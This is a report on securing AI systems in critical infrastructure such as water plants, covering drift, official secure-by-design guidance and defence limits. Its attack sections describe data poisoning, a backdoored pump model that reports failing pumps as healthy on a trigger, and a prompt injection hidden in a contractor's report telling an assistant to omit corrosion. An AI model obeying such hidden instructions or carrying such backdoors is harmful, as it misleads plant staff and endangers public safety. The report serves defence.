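# Securing AI in Critical Infrastructure: Secure Design, Drift Detection, and Defence against Poisoned Data and Adversarial Inputs

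## How AI is used in critical infrastructure and how it can go wrong

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water, transport and health, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy. Operators, the organisations that own or run these systems, have long used statistical models to forecast demand and plan maintenance. They now do some of this work with machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. More recently, operators have begun to add language models, which read and write text, and AI agents, which use a model to choose actions and then carry them out.

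Any of these can go wrong in two ways. The plant or river a model learned about may change until the model's answers no longer fit, with nobody at fault, or someone may deliberately try to make the model give wrong answers. Securing AI in infrastructure covers both. Attackers' own use of AI tools is a separate subject, relevant here only where those tools make an operator's AI easier to reach or fool.

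### A water plant, level by level

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, unlike the information technology (IT) used in an office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts building automation, transport systems and physical access control as OT, along with industrial control systems, and notes that all critical infrastructure contains OT.

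At a plant that turns river water into drinking water for a town, sensors measure flow, pressure, chlorine and turbidity (cloudiness). Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers mounted near the machinery, read the sensors and act on the readings. When chlorine falls below a set value, for example, a controller opens the dosing valve a little. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system oversees the controllers. It gathers the readings, raises alarms and displays the data in the control room, where staff can change the settings. A database called the historian keeps years of readings. Billing, email and planning run on an ordinary office network.

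The Purdue Model sorts such equipment into numbered levels, starting from the physical process and working up. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, used it in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI sits. Applied to the water plant, their scheme looks like this:

| Level | At the water plant | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | None as a rule, but the data for training models comes from here |
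| 1: local controllers | PLCs for dosing and pumping | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, control-room screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Models that predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, planning | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection |

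Real systems do not always follow the Purdue levels. Exame's *Com IA preditiva, Águas do Rio antecipa falhas e acelera consertos* (2026) reports that Águas do Rio, a water company in Rio de Janeiro, has used AI to predict pump faults since March 2026. The system reads the voltage and current of pump motors from their electrical panels, 1,836 signals from 15 groups of pumps, and analyses their frequencies for signs of worn bearings, loose parts or bad connections. At one station, on a network that supplies about 100,000 people, it detected a deteriorating electrical connection before any pump stopped. The planned repair took two hours, whereas an emergency repair could have taken eight. The motors are at Level 0, but their data leaves the plant for a model in the cloud, which sends alerts back by email and WhatsApp.

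AI agents are moving closer to plant operations. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that will monitor control systems and recommend or start corrective actions, while plant staff keep the critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. If operators buy such products, the current split between predictive models at the pumps and agents in the office will not last long.

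### How operators train a model, and why they retrain it

Suppose the operator wants early warning of pump failures. Engineers take records from the historian and pair each stretch of readings, x, with a label, y, for whether the pump failed within the next thirty days. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to minimise the average loss over these records. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model's prediction f(x) departs from y. Next, the engineers test the model on records they kept out of training. If it does well, they deploy it, and it receives new readings without labels, because nobody yet knows which pumps will fail.

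An anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like, without needing labelled data, and raises an alarm when operation deviates from it. This suits plants where serious failures are too rare to provide many examples.

Both kinds of model are trained only on past records, and the records used to test them usually come from the same years. Because plants change, operators retrain the models. At Águas do Rio, the system establishes a baseline for each machine over days or a few weeks of running, sets alert limits from that machine's history, and refines the model using maintenance crews' feedback on each diagnosis. This keeps the model current, but it also allows anyone who can influence the readings or the feedback to influence the next version.

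Attackers elsewhere have exploited AI systems that update continually. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes a handful of real cases, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-analysis service VirusTotal. In each, people fed misleading samples to a system already in use, expecting it to learn from them.

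Language models have a longer supply chain. A developer trains the model on text from many public sources and tunes its behaviour, and the operator usually receives the finished product. At run time, the operator adds written instructions, and the software looks up documents such as manuals and work orders and gives them to the model along with the question. The engineers who understand the pumps know little about the model's training data, and anything in the document store can become an input.

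### Drift

The training records reflect a joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y, which is the product of two factors: P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the model's inputs. For example, a drought may leave a river warmer and cloudier than in any year the treatment plant has on record. The chemistry of treatment has not changed, but the model that recommends doses is now receiving data unlike any it was trained on. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between the inputs and the correct output. If the operator switches to a treatment chemical of a different strength, the same river water needs a different dose, but the model keeps recommending the old one.

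Data drift and concept drift can each cause performance drift, a fall in the deployed model's accuracy, but neither always does. A model may happen to extrapolate well to the drought, for example. CISA and ASD's ACSC group both under "model drift", which they attribute to data that the initial training set did not represent and to changes in the production process. The distinction is useful in practice because data drift can be detected from the inputs alone, whereas concept drift can be detected only when someone learns the correct answer, which can take weeks for pump failures.

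### Poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples and prompt injection

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from so that it learns what the attacker wants. At the water plant, someone with access to the data historian changes the records of past breakdowns so that the warning signs look like normal operation. The live system behaves as before until the next retraining, after which the new model gives no warning of early wear.

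A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning in which the model behaves badly only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. A maintenance model with a backdoor might predict failures well in every test the operator runs, but report any pump as healthy when an unusual, harmless-looking pattern appears in the readings. An attacker can plant a backdoor through poisoned data. A supplier, or someone inside it, can also plant one by tampering with the model before delivery.

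An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to change a model's output, without altering the model itself. In the simplest form, for a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). These attacks first became well known with digital images and were later shown to work on physical objects. Vassilev and colleagues cite black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. At a plant, a marking on a gauge could similarly make a camera system misread a level that a person would read correctly. Attackers have less freedom with sensor data, because readings such as inflow, outflow and tank level have to agree with one another. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar difficulty in network security, where methods borrowed from image attacks tend to produce inputs that could not occur.

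In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. For example, a plant's AI office assistant might summarise contractors' inspection reports, one of which contains an instruction in invisible type to leave out any mention of corrosion. The attack works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which databases execute commands typed into a form.

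### NIST's map of the attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive AI, such as the pump model, from generative AI, such as the office assistant. They classify attacks on each type by stage and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

Attackers can target an AI system during training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while adversarial examples and prompt injection are used during deployment. Backdoor attacks can involve both stages. In the research literature on predictive AI, they are the only attacks that require control of both training data and live inputs, although someone who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor.

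The catalogue's list of attackers' goals borrows from conventional security. An attack on availability denies people timely and reliable use of the system, for instance by poisoning the pump model until its alarms are useless and staff switch it off. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as a report that a failing pump is healthy. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or the data behind it. This matters even for a waterworks, because CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone gets a model past the restrictions its owner placed on it.

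An attacker may be able to alter a model's training data, parameters, source code or live inputs, or may only be able to send queries and read the replies. In generative systems, an attacker may also control resources, meaning the documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. The author of the doctored inspection report needs only this kind of control.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker fully knows the model and its training data, to black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, with grey-box cases between. White-box analysis includes the adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Few real intruders know that much, but researchers assume it to find the worst case. Secrecy protects a model less than an operator might hope. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to deceive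 a classifier, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it, and use that attack on the target.

The catalogue leaves out ordinary inaccuracy, and therefore drift, because no attacker is involved. It also leaves conventional break-ins to other taxonomies. The second omission matters a lot for a water plant, where altering the historian would normally require breaking into a system first.

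A draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* came out on 9 November 2026, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors keep the title and the arrangement by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The emphasis has moved to agents, which now have their own attack index; the 2025 edition covered their security in a two-paragraph section. The draft also uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) attributes the new term to a September 2026 executive order, so it does not reflect a change in the technology.

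The attention to agents makes sense at a plant because agents can change its operations. A hidden instruction that reaches an office assistant produces a misleading summary, but an engineer who knows the pipework may notice the error. If the same instruction reaches an agent with authority over work orders or pumping schedules, the agent cancels an order or changes a schedule.

### Why a plant is harder to secure than an office

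When OT fails, people can get hurt. Since 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states have reported attacks to the FBI, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). The intruders reached controllers that were exposed to the internet and locked staff out. Effects included flooding, boil-water notices, a return to manual operation, and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The attackers did not need to compromise any AI system to do this, but CISA has described related intrusions in which attackers falsified the data on supervisory displays and disabled alarms. An AI model that uses data from such a system would take in the false readings as inputs and learn from them at its next retraining.

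Offices tend to worry first about keeping data confidential, but security for operational technology (OT) has different priorities. NIST keeps a separate guide for it, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues. Julia O'Toole, founder of the security company MyCena, welcomed the guide in Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity* because, she said, OT security has to put availability, safety and the environment first.

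The age of the equipment is another problem, since a controller may stay in service for decades, while an office replaces its laptops every few years. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo remarked in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that many controllers run outdated firmware behind weak passwords. Patching them is hard because an update can mean stopping a process that people need every day, such as a town's water supply. AI is difficult to combine with this equipment because a model may need retraining every few months, on readings from hardware that nobody has altered in fifteen years.

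Timing requirements are also strict. A controller reads its sensors and sets its valves many times a second, and a correct answer that comes late can do as much damage as a wrong one. A slow model can cause such a delay, and so can security checks that an office worker would never notice.

Small utilities have very few people to deal with these problems. Philip Stupak, a former US assistant national cyber director, said a small water utility usually has one to three technical staff, each covering several roles (MeriTalk, *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*, 2026). One of them would have to notice when the pump model drifts.

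Attackers also use AI. On 19 August 2026, five US federal agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on a widely used line of Siemens controllers. John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that the attackers were using AI to write their scripts and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools, which makes the operation easy to repeat against many small targets. This affects an operator's AI indirectly, because easier break-ins give attackers easier access to the sensors and records on which its models depend.

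## The case for building security in: what official guidance asks

Government security agencies want makers to remove most of these weaknesses before an AI system reaches the plant. Under this approach, which they call secure by design, makers treat security as a requirement from the first design decision and carry much of the burden of providing it. Since November 2023, agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and more than a dozen other countries have applied the idea to AI in a series of voluntary joint guidance documents.

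### Why the agencies put the burden on makers

The case for building security in starts from the fact that an AI model is software. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, warns that models may have vulnerabilities or malicious code "like all other software". A model that predicts pump failures, for example, is a file that a program loads and a server runs, and staff log in to change its settings. Many ways of attacking it are therefore familiar, as are remedies such as access controls, patches and backups.

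Neither attacking a computer through an imported model file nor defending against such an attack requires any knowledge of machine learning. Some file formats can carry executable code along with the model's parameters, so opening a downloaded model may let its author take over the computer. In the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, ASD's ACSC (2023) and its counterparts abroad tell developers to treat such a file as untrusted code and isolate it.

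Some research supports this emphasis. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which draws on work by Apruzzese and colleagues, attacking the AI part of a system by ordinary cyber means is often more practical than using the mathematical methods of adversarial machine learning. The survey assumes, however, that the attacker already has access to the network, which nobody needs in order to put a misleading mark on a gauge or hide an instruction in a contractor's report. The agencies accept that AI has weaknesses of its own, including poisoning and prompt injection, and want defences against them added to ordinary security.

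The agencies also argue that building security in early costs less than adding it later. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched the Guidelines, it recalled that Lindy Cameron, then its head, had warned in June 2023 about the perils of retrofitting security into AI systems. The cost argument is especially plausible for machine learning, because a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model that has learned from bad data usually has to be trained again. At a water plant, the replacement model may also have to wait until the process can stop.

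Makers are also better placed to do the work. Suppose a vendor sells the same AI model for pumps to 400 water utilities. If the vendor checks the training data once, each utility does not have to check it separately with only a few technical staff and probably no access to the data. The Guidelines say that users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to assess the risks, so providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) connects this to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which called for a law to stop software makers disclaiming liability for vulnerabilities.

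This is a strong argument, although the Guidelines give no cost figures to support it. It works best for a finished product with one maker and many similar customers. The Guidelines acknowledge that AI supply chains are often more complicated, because providers build other companies' models and data into their own systems. Their definition of a provider also covers any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. A utility that trains its own pump model is therefore a provider and has to carry the security burden itself.

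### From general guidelines to the plant

In June 2023, the Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*, which CISA's *Partner AI Publications* describes as an introduction to the concepts and a look at future threats and mitigations. The Guidelines followed in November. NCSC and CISA led the work, and companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. The Guidelines cover every type of machine learning, but not rule-based systems, and divide a system's life into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

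DHS turned to infrastructure in April 2024, with guidelines for owners and operators. CISA had first analysed risk assessments from the federal agencies that oversee the 16 US infrastructure sectors. Those agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, most commonly predictive ones, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. DHS sorted the risks into three categories:

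- attacks using AI, such as automated malware
- attacks targeting AI systems, such as manipulation of their data
- failures in AI design and implementation

The third category matters because it includes harm without an attacker. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* lists examples such as inconsistent maintenance, brittle systems, and too much or too little reliance on AI. DHS took four functions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to manage all three categories. An operator assigns responsibility for AI risk (govern), works out where and how it uses AI (map), assesses and tracks the risks (measure), and acts on them (manage).

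*Deploying AI Systems Securely* came out in the same month. It is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, so it does not cover a utility that only subscribes to a vendor-hosted service.

Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarises a framework that DHS published in November 2024, which divides responsibilities among five groups. Under the framework, cloud companies should vet their hardware and software suppliers and watch for anomalous activity. Developers should design securely, test for vulnerabilities, and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. Operators should maintain their cybersecurity, monitor how the AI performs, and share the results with developers. These results matter because a developer otherwise seldom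 learns whether a pump that its model classified as healthy later broke down. Universities and consumer advocates should contribute research and help to write standards, while governments should fund research and set rules.

The next document, *AI Data Security* by NSA (2025) and five partner agencies, covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. In December 2025, nine agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published principles on AI in OT for the owners and operators of physical plants. BP, several security companies and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. The principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and embed oversight and failsafes.

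### Design and purchase

An operator's first decision is whether to use AI at all. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need, because a model adds hardware, software and connections to protect. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

The maker then prepares a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, how they could reach it and what would happen if they succeeded. For the pump model, it would cover the historian records used in retraining, the channel through which the supplier sends updates, and the accounts that can change alarm limits. The Guidelines ask makers to consider the effects on users and society if the AI misbehaves or someone compromises it. NSA and its partners tell the deploying organisation to require the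 threat model from the main developer. Plant engineers can then check it for assumptions that do not hold at their site, for example that nobody outside the control room can edit the historian.

The threat model also helps determine which AI to use. A small, simple model may be easier to explain and audit than a large one. If the AI can trigger actions, the Guidelines call for limits on those actions, so an agent that schedules maintenance should not also be able to change a chlorine setting.

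An operator that buys a system relies mainly on the contract to get the maker to build security in. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used software library, the operator can check the list to see whether its pump software, for example, contains it. The agencies say the list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, and refer to a G7 paper that discusses possible additions.

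An operator could not tell from a list of code components alone what data the model learned from. NSA and its partners therefore suggest that buyers require data and model providers to formally certify that their products are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this protection considerably, because a supplier who has never checked could sign in good faith. Evidence of how the supplier filtered the data would be more useful, and the agencies describe it as an ideal.

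The recommended contract terms cover more than the bill of materials. The vendor should disclose where it hosts its models and whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. It should also report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, even if no conventional software vulnerability is involved. A data policy should specify where the plant's data goes and whether the vendor may use it to train models.

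Operators should also have the right to switch AI features off. This is becoming more important as vendors build AI into equipment that plants would buy anyway. If a replacement controller comes with an AI feature that cannot be disabled, the operator has to accept it or find another controller. The agencies tell operators to demand these terms, but they do not explain how a town with one technician would get them from a multinational supplier.

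### Data and testing

Digital signatures are the agencies' main tool for protecting training data. A computer calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the data. The person responsible then signs the hash with a private key, and others can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the data has changed since.

NSA and its partners recommend a procedure in which the original data is signed and whoever revises it signs the revision. The operator keeps the versions in a database where people can add entries but cannot overwrite old ones. Before each training run, someone verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run stops and the operator audits the whole database for changes.

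At the water plant, this would reveal whether an intruder had edited old breakdown records after an engineer signed them. It would not catch false readings from a tampered sensor, because the engineer would have signed them as genuine. The signature establishes provenance, a record of where data came from and who changed it, but not whether the data is true. The agencies therefore also recommend screening data for suspicious entries before training.

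Plant data also needs protection from theft. CISA and ASD's ACSC single out network diagrams, asset inventories and other engineering records, which stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure and voltage readings are normally short-lived, but a model trained on them may retain statistical traces of them for much longer. Operators should therefore know where their training data is stored and which vendor staff can reach it, including staff abroad.

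NSA and its partners advise organisations to inspect an imported model in a secure development zone, away from the live system, and scan it for malicious code before they consider using it. Organisations should then test the model's accuracy and its resistance to deliberate attack. The maker should already have carried out red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and the operator should bring in outside specialists before the system goes live.

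For OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe testing AI in stages that gradually approach the conditions of the real plant. Engineers begin with rough simulations, which are quick to run and change. They then test on more realistic equipment outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, where real devices work with a simulated process. They should test the AI in production only after enough of this earlier testing. Because control systems have timing limits, engineers need to check the AI's speed and its compatibility with older equipment as well as its accuracy.

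Each update requires further testing. The Guidelines point out that changing a model's data or prompts can change its behaviour even if the code stays the same, and they recommend treating a major update as a new version. NSA and its partners go further and call for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. A system that learns from maintenance crews' comments, as the one at Águas do Rio does, would need a check at every refinement. The recommendation makes sense because attackers have exploited continual learning, but a small utility would need the vendor's help to follow it.

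### Deployment and operation

Makers should publish a hash or signature for each finished model so that operators can confirm they have received the right file. Operators should decide who may alter the model and keep the last good version ready in case an update fails. The NSA and its partners suggest that access to the model's parameters should require two people. They also suggest that whoever is accountable for the organisation's cybersecurity should be accountable for its AI. Otherwise, the data team and the security team may each assume that the other is monitoring the model.

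Connecting a plant to an AI system in the cloud can give attackers a new route in. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore recommend a push-based design, in which the plant sends selected data out and the AI system has no permanent access to the plant. An intruder who took over the cloud service could then falsify its recommendations, but could not use the connection to send commands to the controllers. The agencies also want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

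Once the system is running, the operator should keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in those logs so that investigators can tell whether a person or the AI changed a valve setting, for example. Under the Guidelines, the maker should supply good audit logs at no extra charge, which matters to utilities that would otherwise go without them.

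Logs can also show an attack in preparation. NSA and its partners advise operators to look for frequent or repetitive inputs, a possible sign of automated probing. Black-box attacks often rely on such probing, although a patient attacker could spread a few hundred queries over several months. The agencies' rule of thumb is that a gradual change in the model's accuracy suggests drift, while an abrupt one suggests an attack.

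Control-room staff need practice in checking the AI's answers against other evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings and people's own senses. Falsifying the plant's data historian does not change what a mechanic can feel by putting a hand on a pump casing. Staff also need to keep the manual skills for running the plant without AI.

Operators should add AI attacks and failures to their incident plans. NIST intends to update its main incident-response guide for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST is also considering changing its logging advice so that logs preserve the evidence about a model that investigators would need.

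### A worked example: predicting generator failures

CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate the purchasing decision with a fictional organisation considering AI for maintaining an industrial generator. Generator failures are causing high downtime and maintenance costs, and the organisation wants 30 days' warning of each failure. The AI will need past sensor readings and maintenance records, and must process large amounts of data in near-real time.

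The organisation sets its safety and security requirements before it buys a system. The system must protect the collected data in storage and in transit, and log any access or change. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. Alarms must rarely be false, and must come with enough context for staff to act on them.

The project succeeds if it reduces downtime by 25%, cuts maintenance costs by 15% and improves overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. This last measure, common in manufacturing, combines the share of planned time a machine runs, its speed and the share of its output that is good.

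Setting figures in advance gives the organisation grounds to reject a product that sounds impressive but saves nothing. However, a requirement that false alarms be "rare" still needs a number. If an organisation has 50 generators and 20 failures a year, a model that assesses every generator daily makes 18,250 assessments a year. If 1% of those produced a false alarm, staff would get about 180 false alarms for 20 real failures, and might well start to ignore all the alarms.

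The success metrics would also miss several kinds of attack, because they measure average business results. Suppose each unexpected failure stops a generator for 10 hours, while a planned repair takes 2. Without AI, the 20 failures cause 200 hours of downtime a year, and the organisation needs to get below 150. A model that predicts 12 of the failures reduces the total to 12 × 2 + 8 × 10 = 104 hours, a cut of 48%. If an attacker suppresses five of those 12 warnings, the total rises to 7 × 2 + 13 × 10 = 144 hours. That is still a cut of 28%, so the project meets its downtime target even though the attacker has chosen which five generators fail without warning.

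Other attacks would affect the metrics differently:

| Attack | Effect on the success metrics | Where it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned maintenance records that make wear look normal | Smaller savings, perhaps still on target | Signature checks; a review of each missed failure |
| Backdoor in the supplied model | None until the trigger appears | Supplier checks, though tests may miss it |
| Altered readings that hide wear in one generator | One additional failure, lost in the average | Comparison with independent sensors |
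| Theft of plant data | None | Access logs |
| Use of the AI's connection to enter the plant network | None until the intruder acts | Network monitoring |
| A flood of false alarms | Higher costs and possibly more downtime | The metrics themselves |

The agencies' example names only one risk, that the organisation might replace equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, a failure that the model does not predict, which is what a saboteur would want. Business metrics do not have to serve as security tests, though, and the agencies recommend red teaming and detailed logs elsewhere in the same document.

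The agencies' separate monitoring example only partly closes this gap. It uses statistical process control, which flags unusual values, to find outliers in the model's predicted downtime. This would probably miss a suppressed warning, because the prediction for a failing generator would look like the prediction for a healthy one. An operator could do better by comparing every failure with the model's predictions for the preceding 30 days and investigating each one the model missed, even if the yearly targets were met.

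### Standards and profiles

Operators who want more precise requirements will find few written for plants. CISA and ASD's ACSC say current international standards for AI are broadly designed for IT environments. They still direct operators to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose TS 104 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Related ETSI reports provide a guide to AI cybersecurity and cover data supply chain security. Operators must judge how far each requirement suits OT.

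In the US, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use, to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each of the framework's security outcomes in each of those areas, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*.

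Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions several measures that would suit a plant well: separate identities and credentials for AI systems, tested backups of critical AI assets, and predefined conditions for disabling an AI's autonomy. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. Collins (2025) reports in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

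A profile for infrastructure is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out NIST's plan for one in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note published on 7 April 2026. The profile would guide operators in managing AI risks and help them state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers could act on. That could help the small utility with its contract, since many buyers asking for the same things have more influence than one.

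The note covers conditions that general AI guidance tends to neglect, such as old equipment, widely scattered sites and limited resources. It also stresses resistance to adversarial attack at every stage of an AI system's life. One example is a plant-monitoring system hardened against adversarial inputs and monitored for changes outside "verified regions of validity", the conditions in which tests have shown that the model works. Such a system would be protected against both attackers and drift.

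Other aims will be harder to meet. Sheh and Stanley say infrastructure has stringent requirements, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and explainability. Language models usually have some randomness built in, and CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT. A strict profile could therefore exclude many current products, while a lenient one would add little to the existing principles.

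As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the infrastructure profile. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work, but gives no date for a draft. The page for NIST's wider AI programme, updated on 30 September, lists cybersecurity for critical infrastructure as an area of work but does not list a draft.

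That page uses "super intelligence" for AI, as the September executive order requires. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that earlier documents can keep the old wording, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still use it. An operator may therefore find both terms in its paperwork for the same pump model.

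## Three other views of where protection should come from

A utility with one technician cannot follow all the agencies' guidance at once, so it has to choose where to start. Three groups of specialists would start somewhere other than the maker's design process. Many researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models, doubt that the recommended defences will stop a capable attacker. Many industrial security practitioners expect intruders to ignore the model and use a stolen password. Safety engineers assume that any model will eventually fail and want to make sure nobody gets hurt when it does.

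### Researchers who doubt the defences

Adversarial machine learning researchers judge a defence by the strongest possible attack against it. Designers often test a defence on known attacks, but one that blocks nearly all of them may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites adaptive attacks that bypassed more than 50 published defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke a further 12 recent defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

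Good average results can hide this weakness. Suppose a filter on the plant's office assistant stops 99% of hidden instructions. That is good protection against someone who tries once, but an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field has not solved even its "toy" problems. One is stopping an attacker who can change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. Language models are harder to defend because an attacker can write any text. A defender therefore cannot define a set of permitted changes and prove that the model withstands them all. Developers also update many models without notice, so a test result may describe a version that is no longer in use.

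NIST accepts that the defences are incomplete. Announcing an earlier edition of its attack catalogue in January 2024, NIST said that no foolproof method yet existed for protecting AI from misdirection, and that developers and users should be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. Apostol Vassilev, one of the catalogue's authors, said that people who deny the unsolved theoretical problems are "selling snake oil". In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues list limits for each main type of defence:

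| Defence | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data | Expensive, and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Randomised smoothing | Adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer | The proof covers only changes up to a certain size, and typically only some inputs |
| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that no small change can alter the output | Costly, hard to apply to large models, and restricted to certain operations |
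| Data sanitisation | Removes suspicious records before training | Less effective when a stealthy attacker changes few records |
| Backdoor detection | Tries to reconstruct the trigger, or inspects the finished model | Mostly designed for image classifiers and triggers that never vary |
| Prompt-injection defences | Filter out instructions in untrusted text, or train the model to ignore them | Do not protect fully against every technique |

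Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial inputs as they arrive is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly.

In practice, the researchers worry about false confidence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed tests can invalidate any guarantee or certification based on them. A utility might let its office assistant close work orders only because a red-team report on it was clean. The report would show only that those testers failed to break the assistant in the time they had. *Adversarial Alignment* adds that attacks on language models take so much computing that many outside researchers will not attempt them, so a weak defence may survive because nobody has tested it properly.

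An operator who accepted this argument would first ask the vendor to say who had tried to break its defences, what they knew and how long they spent. The operator would then design the system assuming that the defences will fail. Vassilev and colleagues suggest, for example, dividing the work among several language models with different permissions.

The argument is strong against vendors who promise immunity, but CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators that incidents are inevitable. A defence that experts can break may still be worth having. Vassilev and colleagues point out that testing can close off many routes of attack, so that an attack takes more effort or skill than most attackers have. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Whether an operator should plan for the worst case depends on who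 is likely to attack.

### Practitioners who would start with the network

In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* (2026), Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), said that companies following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards for industrial control systems, an operator groups its equipment into zones and defines conduits, the only permitted routes between them. The network blocks all traffic that the operator has not explicitly allowed, so if a new controller's AI feature tries to contact its maker's cloud without that permission, the message does not leave the zone.

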